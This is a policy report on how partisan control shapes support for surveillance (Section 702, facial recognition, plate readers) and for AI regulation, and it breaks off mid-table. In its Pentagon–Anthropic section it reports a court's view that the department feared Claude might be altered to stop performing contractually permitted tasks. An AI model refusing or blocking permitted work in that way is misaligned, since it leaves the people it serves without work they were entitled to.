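Differences between the bills may explain some of the large controller effect that the table seems to show among politicians. The official targets were foreigners abroad in both years. However, the 2024 law made more than 50 changes to the surveillance rules, many of them meant to protect Americans, whereas the 2026 bill was a stopgap without a warrant requirement. Some Democrats may have been holding out for reform regardless of who was president.

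The dispute over Pulte is better evidence that it mattered who controlled the surveillance, because it unfolded under one president. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes a collapse in Democratic support after his appointment. *Senate Democrats Aren’t Happy About Trump’s Spy Law Ultimatum* (Sledge, 2026) reports that when Trump nominated Jay Clayton for the job, Senate Democrats thought renewal was on a "glide path" until Trump paused the nomination. These senators seem to have cared about who ran the system as well as which party did.

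However, EPIC's *FISA Sec. 702 myth vs. reality one pager* (2026) argues that Pulte wasn't the main cause, since Congress had already failed to pass a long-term renewal before his appointment. Republican opposition fits that account. The Republicans who voted no defied their own president, and one of them, Thomas Massie, said that Republican votes depended on a warrant requirement for US citizens.

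The law lapsed on June 12, but the collection continued because the court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. Its orders stay in force until they expire, which privacy advocates calculate will be on March 17, 2027. The lapse is therefore weak evidence against the idea of a ratchet.

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, and some of the party's leaders on intelligence, including Himes and Senator Mark Warner, responded by trying to renew Section 702 before the new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Himes predicting "a very different 702" if renewal waited until 2027. Both men were willing to extend the power while Trump was still president, so not every Democrat's position depends on who holds the White House. *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass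 Bills* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that on December 7 dozens of House members from both parties were urging leaders to keep the renewal out of must-pass bills.

### Where voters stood on Section 702

Judging by the few polls, voters changed their views less than politicians did. In 2023, under Biden, an AP-NORC poll found that Democrats and Republicans had similar views of surveillance tactics, according to SecurityWeek. PBS's *Democrats and Republicans are skeptical of U.S. espionage, says AP-NORC poll* reports that, overall, 28% supported the government listening without a warrant to phone calls made outside the United States, and 44% opposed it. In AP-NORC's 2021 poll, opposition to listening to calls within the country was much higher in both parties.

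In March 2026 Demand Progress, an advocacy group that wants limits on the law, published an online poll of 1,251 likely voters. It found that 12% wanted Congress to renew the powers without reforms (17% of Republicans, 9% of Democrats and 8% of independents). Another 37% wanted no renewal at all, a view held by 46% of Democrats and 45% of independents. About half chose another answer.

Republican voters were more willing than Democrats to renew the law unchanged, as a controller effect would predict under Trump, but the gap was only 8 points. The gap between Republican representatives and Republican voters was much larger, since about 91% of the House Republicans voting in June backed an extension without a warrant requirement. The wording of the question may have lowered support in both parties, because "without reforms" suggests that the law needs some. Few people think about Section 702.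 Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that most Americans don't discuss surveillance law over dinner, so a different question could easily have produced a different answer.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US military was using Anthropic's Claude AI models. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and two days later it refused.

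On March 3 Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising its position, and that the designation didn't rest on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under this ruling the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but the government couldn't order other agencies to cut ties or tell military contractors to stop unrelated business with the company.

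On September 25 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a different rule. The decision lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the contract allowed. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and there appears to have been no later ruling or settlement by early December.

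The dispute therefore ended, for now, with the Pentagon free to use other suppliers and Anthropic to keep its terms. Both rulings concerned how the government may treat a supplier and left open whether it may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale. "Any lawful use" could cover much of this monitoring, because agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine and search that data much faster than analysts can.

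Support for company limits crossed party lines in polls that asked in general terms, but split by party when a question asked people to choose between a company and the Pentagon. One possible reason is that people asked about limits on surveillance think about being watched, whereas people asked to choose also learn which side the Trump administration is on. If so, the second question measures trust in whoever controls the surveillance as well as views on surveillance itself.

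Poll answers could also depend on which side's wording of the demand is used. Hegseth asked for "any lawful use", which suggests that the law already sets enough limits. Demand Progress, whose March poll covered both the dispute and Section 702, described the same demand in a press release as "unrestricted access" to the technology "for military and surveillance purposes". A respondent could reasonably accept Hegseth's version but reject the one in the press release.

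### Whether the word "Americans" changes the answer

The polls suggest that people in both parties object when a question describes the targets as ordinary Americans, and that Republicans often stop objecting when it names a suspect group. The table combines PRRI's and Pew's results with three from the 2025 YouGov poll. PRRI published only the share opposed to the protest database, so the table's figures for that question are upper limits on support.

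| Survey | Measure | Target | Democrats who accept it | Republicans who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2025 | Monitoring online activity | US citizens | 23% | 42% |
| YouGov, 2025 | Monitoring online activity | Political activists | 29% | 72% |
| YouGov, 2025 | Monitoring online activity | Illegal immigrants | 46% | 89% |
| PRRI, 2026 | Database of personal data | Americans who protest government actions | At most 7% | At most 35% |
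| Pew, 2026 | Arrest | US citizens who help others avoid enforcement | Small minority | 76% |
| PRRI, 2026 | Loss of citizenship and deportation | US citizens determined to be a threat | 20% | 55% |

The YouGov rows are the fairest comparison because they all use the same measure. Republicans were 30 points more willing to have the government monitor "political activists" than "US citizens", compared with 6 points for Democrats, even though most political activists in the United States are citizens.

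It is harder to explain why most Republicans opposed the database of protesters in PRRI's survey, eight months after most had accepted the monitoring of activists. The word "Americans" may have made the difference. Other possible explanations are the idea of a permanent file, which sounds more intrusive than online monitoring, and the killings in Minneapolis a few weeks before the survey.

In the last two rows, most Republicans accepted harsh treatment even of citizens when told that those citizens had helped others avoid enforcement or been "determined to be a threat." In Phillips and colleagues' sentencing experiments, what a person had done mattered far more than party, and the same may be true here. But the phrase "determined to be a threat" leaves out who decides, so respondents who trust the administration may read it as an established fact.

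Democrats' answers show much less about the effect of the target, because Democrats opposed nearly everything in the table while Trump was president. They were twice as willing to accept monitoring of illegal immigrants as of citizens, which suggests that the target matters to them too, but nobody knows how they would answer PRRI's questions under a Democratic president.

Politicians seem to understand that public support depends on how the target is labelled. In the Section 702 debate, supporters describe a programme that targets foreign terrorists and hackers, while critics describe one that searches Americans' messages, and both descriptions are accurate. A ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" is ambiguous in the same way, because officials could say that a system that collects both Americans' and foreigners' messages is aimed only at the foreigners.

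To test how much the label matters, researchers could ask PRRI's question about a protest database and randomly describe the targets as "Americans who protest", "people who protest" or "activists who protest", with the rest of the question unchanged. If Republican opposition were much lower in the "activists" version, the 65% would reflect the label more than a settled objection to recording protesters.

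## Support for overseeing AI itself

In the Pentagon dispute, an AI company tried to limit what the government could do with its product. AI oversight reverses those roles, with laws and agencies that inspect, license or monitor AI developers, AI systems or the people who use them. Support for this oversight could also depend on its target and on which party runs it. Majorities of both American parties currently want more AI regulation, but the party with more confidence in the government to carry it out has already changed with the presidency.

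### Who the targets are

| What the regulator watches | How it works | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Developers report any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation | The few companies that can afford such training |
| Chips | Sellers need a licence to export the most powerful AI chips | Chip makers and foreign buyers |
| Model tests | Government or outside testers check whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon | The developer |
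| Users' requests | Software scans what people type for signs of misuse, and staff review what it flags | Anyone who uses a chatbot |

Rules on training runs, chips and model tests apply to companies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, far beyond what a small business could afford. Joe Biden set a reporting threshold ten times higher in a 2023 executive order. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which was much easier than removing a surveillance database would be.

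Scanning users' requests is closer to ordinary surveillance. AI companies already do this under their own policies, and a law could require it or make them report suspicious requests to the police. About half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). One in five used them for medical advice and one in ten for emotional support, so anyone reading the requests would learn private things about ordinary people.

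### How much regulation Americans want

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans twice in 2026 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March, 65% of 1,330 adults said too little and 8% said too much, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gives both results by party, reports that 68% said too little in June and July, a rise small enough to be due to chance.

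Majorities of both parties wanted more regulation, and an analyst at the center concluded that the demand is not partisan. But in the first survey, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say they wanted more, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

Pollsters who asked about specific rules found smaller gaps. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports a March poll. University of Maryland researchers asked about companies' duty to disclose information.

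| Statement | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI, Feb.–Mar. (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| The same, June–July (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Government should formally review the most advanced models before release (Star-Telegram) | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Companies should tell the government, on request, how they trained AI that makes decisions (University of Maryland) | 76% | 77% | −1 |
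| Favour regulating AI (Axios) | 56% | 61% | −5 |

The partisan gap is widest on the question about what the government has done. Respondents in 2026 were judging Trump's government, so some Democrats may have been expressing disapproval of Trump, and some Republicans may have been defending him. This explanation is an inference, because the polls also differed in their samples and wording.

Democrats and Republicans agree more about regulating AI than about regulating business in general. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose the same answer when asked which of two concerns about regulating AI worried them more. When the question was about business, 65% of Democrats chose one answer and 61% of Republicans chose the other. Demand Progress campaigns on AI policy, but political scientists at the University of Massachusetts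 Amherst found similar agreement in 2025 on whether the government should strictly regulate AI, where they had expected a party divide, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

### Wanting a rule without trusting the regulator

Republicans' and Democrats' confidence in the government to regulate AI moved in opposite directions in Pew surveys between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from Biden to Trump. A separate Pew survey in March 2025 found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so (Tech Brew, 2025).

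In both parties, many people's trust therefore depends on who regulates. But besides its politics, the EU differs from the Trump administration in having passed a broad AI law, and some Democrats may trust it for that reason.

In Annenberg's and Pew's figures from early 2026, 77% of Democrats wanted more regulation and 74% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If the two samples were alike, at least 51% of Democrats held both views (77 + 74 − 100). For Republicans, the minimum is 14% (53 + 61 − 100).

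So at least half of Democrats wanted more regulation from a government they doubted could do it well. With surveillance, by contrast, people who distrust the government tend to want it to have less power. This is probably because people worried about surveillance expect the government to be too hard on people like them, while Democrats in 2026 may have expected it to be too soft on AI companies.

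If that is right, a party's demand for oversight of companies could rise when it loses the White House and fall when it returns. The little evidence from Biden's presidency doesn't fit this neatly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, between which the share of local officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Support rose more among Republicans, though the difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant. Democrats were more supportive in both years, so their lead on regulation doesn't come only from being in opposition.

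### Signs that the parties are separating

The longest frequent record of opinion on AI by party is in *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026). Jones surveyed 11 Americans every day from April 2024, 8,551 in all by the end of May 2026. They rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a scale from −3 to +3. The average fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. Republicans' average overtook Democrats' in December 2024 and stayed ahead.

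Jones suggests that people's support for powerful new technologies may depend on how much power their party has in Washington. The timing fits only roughly, because in December 2024 Trump had won the election but hadn't taken office, though Republicans may have been reacting to the policies they expected. The monthly figures also come from only about 330 people, split between the parties, who take paid surveys on Prolific. Because the data cover one change of president, they can't show whether the parties would switch back under a Democrat.

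Supporting AI development also does not mean opposing its oversight. Republicans were the more enthusiastic party in Jones's data, but most of them told Annenberg that the government had regulated too little.

State politics offers an account of how agreement could break down. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. They identify four things that can make an AI bill partisan:

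- **The problem it addresses.** Legislators may see AI as a source of bias, for example, or as a race with other countries.
- **The policy tool.** A task force to study AI is less divisive than a binding rule.
- **The people who lobby for it.** Academics can win over both parties more easily than civil rights groups or technology executives, whom legislators may associate with one side.
- **The policy area it falls under.** The parties already have opposing positions on criminal justice, so an AI bill about policing inherits that conflict.

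AI touches many subjects, so bill sponsors could choose a policy area where the parties already cooperated, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". They found broad support in both parties at first. Cooperation grew harder as AI became tied to subjects that one party dominated, lobbyists coordinated better, and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

The survey predates ChatGPT, and only 129 legislative offices responded, a rate of about 2%. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that passed, so their cases better explain how legislators reached agreement than why they failed to.

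National politics has since provided some of these triggers. In December 2025 Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), an essay on Schneier on Security, argues that the order clarified where the parties stand. However, Politico's *Poll* (2026) describes a split among Republicans, in which Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposes Trump's effort to override state laws. In Utah, the administration told state Republicans that it categorically opposed an AI safety bill.

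Competition with China may divide the parties further. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of Americans thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep a lead. Republicans might come to see a regulator who can delay a model's release as helping China, while Democrats see the same regulator as a safety inspector. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that more Republicans still favour regulation than oppose it, even when pollsters mention China.

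### What experiments have tested

As of December 2026, no known experiment has randomly varied which party proposes or runs AI regulation while keeping the regulation the same, though two come close.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether the government or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

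People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. Americans preferred government regulation to self-regulation by firms. Neither people's preferences between proposals nor their general support for AI regulation varied with whether they leaned left or right. How risky and unpredictable they thought AI was, and how much they expected it to affect them, mattered more.

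This is the best evidence that support for AI oversight doesn't follow political lines. It only partly tests whether support depends on who controls the oversight, because the proposals named "the government" without saying which party ran it. Comparing left and right across seven countries could also hide a partisan split among Americans.

The other experiment did vary party, but it was the party of a political candidate. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,200 Americans and told each one that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district held a certain position on AI. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters said they were more likely to vote for a Republican who supported laws that make AI companies liable for harm to children, and Harris voters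 said the same about a Democrat.

Neither party's voters therefore see liability for AI companies as the other party's cause. Toscano and Stone advise some scepticism about how people say they would vote. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, also campaigns against the federal override of state AI laws. Protecting children is an unusually easy cause to support, so the result may not hold for a licensing agency or reports on training runs.

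### Whether AI companies will stay non-partisan targets

The main reason to expect AI oversight to avoid the partisan split over surveillance is that it mostly targets companies whose products people in both parties use. In Pew's survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 24% used Google's Gemini, so a Democrat who wants the government to inspect OpenAI isn't asking it to inspect Republicans. AI also affects people directly, which should weaken the influence of party if Druckman and Klar are right that partisanship matters most on issues without direct personal consequences.

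Opposition to building data centres nearby rose by 15 points among Republicans between Annenberg's two surveys, from 39% to 54%, and by 12 points among Democrats. Republican opposition grew although Trump's AI policy favours expanding infrastructure. Republican voters also differ from the president on testing. In a May 2026 poll by a group that advocates AI safeguards, 71% preferred mandatory tests of AI models and 17% preferred voluntary ones, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026).

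The argument weakens if people come to associate AI companies with a political party, and some evidence suggests that this has begun. Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats' views had become much less favourable and Republicans' more favourable, according to The Washington Times (2026), which cites the Axios Harris Poll 100. Pew found no meaningful party difference in distrust of AI developers in 2024, but a 12-point gap in 2026.

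These surveys asked about AI companies as a group, but people could come to see individual companies as allies or opponents of their party. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok chatbot, spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, and Anthropic has been fighting Trump's administration in court. Some Democrats might want tougher inspections of Musk's company than of Anthropic, and some Republicans the reverse. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by asking the same question about inspections and varying which company it names.

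Signals from party leaders could have a similar effect. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* reports an experiment in which Americans moved their positions towards Trump's. Republicans who cared about an issue were less likely to follow a liberal signal from Trump on it, but more responsive to a conservative one. Deregulation is a traditional conservative position, so the Republicans who care most about AI could be the most likely to follow Trump in opposing its regulation. The experiment didn't test AI regulation, and so far most Republicans haven't followed Trump on it.

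Democrats may also be gaining a reputation as the party of AI regulation. In April 2026, 51% of voters said Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans would, according to Fox News. By September Democrats had a significant advantage, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. The polls come from different pollsters, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend. But if voters come to see regulation as a Democratic cause, Republicans may start to judge it on partisan grounds.

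### When oversight reaches users

Monitoring users' requests lacks the protection that comes from targeting companies. Someone has to decide which requests are dangerous, and the parties may disagree outside a few clear cases, such as instructions for making nerve gas. One administration might ask companies to report people who want advice on avoiding immigration agents, and the next might ask them to use the same software to report people who want to build untraceable guns, so the targets would come from opposite political sides.

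*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) examines support in Germany and the United States for four aims in moderating AI's answers: accuracy, safety, reducing bias and promoting a better society. The researchers expected Republicans to resist moderation that seemed ideological, such as reducing bias, but to accept more of it for safety. They expected Democrats to support reducing bias and promoting a better society more than Republicans did, and supporters of the German Greens to favour all four aims.

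These were only predictions, and they concern what users see rather than whether anyone watches them, so they are a weak guide to opinion on monitoring. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security. That worry could make both parties oppose scanning users' requests. It could also weaken once people hear that the scanning is meant to catch extremists, as Republicans' objections to monitoring "US citizens" did when YouGov asked about "political activists". People who support testing a company's model may not support reading its customers' messages, so a law that combined the two could lose the agreement that testing has on its own.

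## Rules that could keep support when power changes hands

Legislators can limit what the next government may do with a surveillance system through court approval, bans, expiry dates, audits and local control. Psychologists have also tested exercises that change how people judge a rule, such as asking them to choose it without knowing which side they will be on. No known experiment has tested any of these remedies while varying which party an AI system watches, so the evidence for each is indirect.

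### Court approval

When officials need a judge's permission to watch someone, the party in power does not have the final say over who is watched. A judge also asks what the person has done, and in Phillips and colleagues' sentencing experiments, an offender's conduct mattered far more than their party.

The best evidence that court approval affects public support is an experiment from July 2013, a month after Edward Snowden's first disclosures. Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) reports that interviewers asked 2,002 adults whether they would favour or oppose the government collecting communications data, randomly varying four parts of the description. The questionnaire, Pew Research Center's *July 11-14 and 18-21, 2013 Omnibus surveys* (2013), shows that every version covered "nearly all" phone calls or emails in the United States.

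| What varied | Effect on support |
|---|---|
| "With court approval", or no mention of courts | 12 points higher with approval |
| "Part of anti-terrorism efforts", or no purpose given | 9 points higher with the purpose |
| Data such as times and numbers, or the content of messages | Higher for data only |
| Phone calls or emails | Almost none |

About 1,000 people heard each option, so the margin of error on these differences is about 4 points. Support was 41% when people were told that the programme collected only data, with court approval, to fight terrorism, and 16% when they were told that it collected content and heard nothing about courts or terrorism. More people opposed than favoured the programme in every version.

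Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly, so court approval seems to raise support in both parties without bringing them closer together. In the invented example, 60% of each party accepts the tool when it targets the other party, and 20% accepts it when it targets its own party. If court approval added 12 points to both figures, worst-case support would rise from 20% to 32%, but the gap would still be 40 points. The experiment can't show whether a judge's involvement would narrow that gap, because every version involved surveillance of nearly everyone and Barack Obama was president throughout.

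Court approval also helps only if people think the courts set adequate limits. A special surveillance court had been renewing the real phone records programme every few months. Yet Pew Research Center's *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* (2013), a companion survey of 1,480 adults, found that 56% said the courts did not set adequate limits, including 59% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. Among people who thought the limits were adequate, 75% approved of the programme and 21% disapproved, compared with 36% and 62% among those who didn't. The 39-point difference in approval is more than three times the effect of mentioning a court in the experiment. Part of the difference probably comes from people who already liked the programme and so assumed the limits were adequate.

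Slate's *How to Get More People to Approve of the NSA's Data Snooping* (2013) called the phrase "court approval" a little misleading, because the surveillance court worked in secret and heard only the government's side. In 2015 Congress let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. That change doesn't help with Section 702, under which no judge reviews individual targets.

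### Bans and exemptions

A category-wide ban forbids a use of AI surveillance, such as scanning faces at protests, whoever the target is. Exemptions let an official allow the scanning when a particular protest seems dangerous. The party in power can then choose the targets again, and its officials may find the other side's protests more dangerous than their own.

In the example of the invented tool, a ban could win more support than the tool's separate poll results suggest. Suppose everyone who accepts the tool against their own party also accepts it against the other. Each party then has 20% who accept both uses, 40% who accept it only against opponents, and 40% who reject both. With exemptions, people who accept it only against opponents get what they want whenever their party governs. With a ban, they have to choose between scanning both parties' protests and scanning neither. If more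 than a quarter of them prefer neither, most people in both parties would support the ban.

Nobody appears to have run this comparison with real respondents, but polls on facial recognition suggest that a ban will last longer if it covers specific uses rather than the whole technology. Far more people accept using it to find a missing child than to identify protesters. A ban on all police use forbids searches that most people want, and it can become hard to defend when crime rises. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022, and Virginia also reversed most of a near-total ban within about a year. Kugler's proposal avoids this problem by setting tiers of rules for different uses.

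Narrow bans are easier to get around. Kugler warned that minor offences could be used as a pretext, so any exception for criminal suspects has to name serious offences. Police can also ask someone else to run the search. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring departments to do this, despite bans in both cities.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a power unless the legislature votes to renew it, so opponents don't have to find a majority for repeal. This counters the tendency of surveillance powers to grow and not be cut back. The section of the Patriot Act behind the phone records programme expired on June 1, 2015, and the law that revived it the next day ended bulk collection. The deadline gave critics leverage, though an appeals court ruling against the programme that May also helped them.

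An expiry date does little if legislators vote as their own party's supporters wish, because most of the ruling party's voters always accept the invented tool. A government with 52% of the seats could renew the tool's approval every time. An expiry date protects the opposition only where renewal needs some of its votes, as it usually does in the US Senate, where most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to advance.

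People may also be more willing to renew a familiar programme than to approve a new one. In July 2013, 50% of Americans approved of the government's existing data collection, but no hypothetical version in the wording experiment got more than 41%. Pew Research Center attributes this to the difference between what the government is doing and what it might do. However, only the hypothetical question included the phrase "nearly all", which could account for some of the gap.

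An expiry clause also has to end existing court orders. When Section 702 lapsed in 2026, collection continued under an order that was still in force. Legislators also have to choose when the deadline falls. A vote soon after a change of government gives the new ruling party's voters a say, but the party knows it will control the tool for years. Shortly before a close election, neither party knows who will control it next, so both have more reason to be careful.

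### Independent audits

Many surveillance systems can record who ran each search, whom they searched for and what reason they gave. Outside auditors can check a sample of these records and publish what they find. Much of the swing in support when power changes hands comes from guesswork, since people whose party is out of power often suspect that the government is watching their side. Published audits could give them evidence to test that suspicion.

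That suspicion was common in 2013. In Pew Research Center's companion survey, 70% thought the government was using the data for more than terrorism investigations. Of those people, 13% said without prompting that it had a political agenda or was targeting people politically. Approval was 71% among people who thought the government used the data only against terrorism and 43% among those who didn't. An audit proving that the data was used only against terrorism might raise approval among people who doubt this, but the survey can't show that it would, because people who already support a programme may be more inclined to trust how it is used.

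Auditors also need a large sample to find rare abuses. If 1 search in 100 is improper, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 1 in 1,000 is improper, the chance falls to 26%, and auditors would need to sample about 3,000 searches to reach 95%. Political misuse could be rarer than that and still do serious damage.

Search logs show why police used a surveillance tool only if officers enter their real reasons. The public learned that police had used plate readers in an abortion case because a Texas officer typed that reason into the log. A vague entry such as "investigation" would have hidden it. Governments can also remove the auditors. In January 2025 Donald Trump fired the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews federal counterterrorism surveillance, leaving it without a quorum.

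More information may also reduce support. FCW's *When Americans approve of government surveillance* (2015) describes a Pew survey, taken nearly two years after the Snowden disclosures, which found that the more people learned about surveillance programmes, the less confidence they had in them. This is an argument against audits only if the sole aim is high approval, since support that disappears once people know what a programme does would also have disappeared in the next scandal.

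### Local control of police technology

Some cities require the elected council to approve each surveillance tool before the police can buy it, which moves control from the president's party to local officials. Schiff and colleagues found that while Joe Biden was president, Republicans trusted a sheriff's office with AI much more than they trusted the FBI with it. This suggests that local control could keep some support when the presidency changes parties.

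Evanston, a suburb of Chicago, switched off its Flock license plate readers in August 2025 and moved to end its contract, shortly after the Illinois secretary of state found that the company had broken the law. The company took cameras down, then put some back without permission, and the city had to order it to remove them again.

Leaving the network doesn't stop neighbouring towns from photographing Evanston's drivers, and federal agencies have their own tools. Local control can also leave the local minority unprotected. Where one party wins every council election, its supporters have almost no chance of becoming the target, and Weingast's theory predicts that they will have little reason to protect the other side. Voters can loosen local rules, as San Francisco's did in 2024 when they let the police try new surveillance technology for a year before seeking approval.

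### Asking about the other party first

Another approach, which doesn't change the law, is to ask people to imagine the other party in power. A pollster might ask Republicans whether a Democratic president should be able to track conservative activists' phones before asking whether a Republican president should be able to track left-wing activists' phones.

An experiment from 1948 suggests that the order of questions could matter. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters come in and report the news as they saw it. About 37% said yes when asked this first, compared with 73% when they had already been asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. Many people who had claimed a freedom for their own side felt bound to grant it to the other, which researchers call the norm of evenhandedness. *Generalization of classic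 question order effects across cultures* (2020) tested a question-order effect of this kind with 25,640 respondents in the United States and 11 other countries, and found it in the countries that met conditions set out in advance.

Nobody appears to have tried this on surveillance by party. It would have the least effect on people who sincerely believe the other side is more dangerous, because they would see no inconsistency in their answers. Some might also conclude they should use the tool before their opponents can. Someone who gives an answer to look fair in an interview may not stick to it until the next vote.

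### Choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1971 that fair principles are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) turned this idea into an exercise and tested it in seven experiments with 6,261 participants.

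1. Participants read a dilemma and imagine that they have an equal chance of being each person affected. They say what they would want for purely selfish reasons.
2. They then read the ordinary version of the dilemma and say what is morally right.

In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person into its path. Behind the veil, a participant has an equal chance of being any of the six, so the chance of surviving is 5 in 6 if the person is pushed and 1 in 6 if not. People who had reasoned this way were more likely to approve of pushing afterwards. To test whether the arithmetic alone caused this, the researchers gave a comparison group a dilemma about a self-driving car with the odds reversed, which required similar sums but didn't give people an equal chance of being each person. The veil still had the stronger effect.

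A follow-up is closer to the problem of partisan double standards because the participants had something at stake. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked participants whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived first. The table shows the share who said yes in the larger of two studies.

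| Age of participant | Without the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The exercise removed the difference between age groups, but only 37 people over 60 completed it and passed the comprehension checks. When the researchers included everyone who had failed a check, the figure for older people after the exercise was 55%.

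Party could work like age. In the game about divided citizens, a group gets 5 if the government attacks it, 9 if it stands by while the government attacks the other group, and 8 if there is no attack. Someone with an equal chance of being in either group expects 7 from an attack, which is less than 8, so they should choose a rule against attacks.

But the same reasoning can endanger small groups. If only one person in ten belongs to the target group, the expected payoff from an attack is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 9, or 8.6, and a selfish person behind the veil would allow it. This fits the trolley results, where the exercise made people more willing to sacrifice one person to benefit others.

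Rawls thought that people who didn't know the odds would protect whoever ended up worst off, and work on AI has found something similar. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* examines a proposal to choose the principles that govern AI from behind the veil, since the public can evaluate a principle more easily than thousands of separate decisions. In the paper's experiments, people behind the veil reasoned more about fairness and gave priority to helping the least advantaged, according to Dolan (2023), in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”*. No known study has applied the veil to surveillance, so we don't know what people would choose there. A test should therefore include a small, unpopular group as well as the two main parties.

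### What 25 interventions achieved

In the largest experiment on changing partisans' minds, published in 2024, Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 short interventions on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. They chose the 25 from 252 submitted by academics and campaigners.

| Outcome (0 to 100) | Interventions that reduced it | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility to the other party | 23 of 25 | 10.5 points |
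| Support for undemocratic practices | 6 of 25 | 5.8 points |
| Support for partisan violence | 5 of 25 | 2.8 points |

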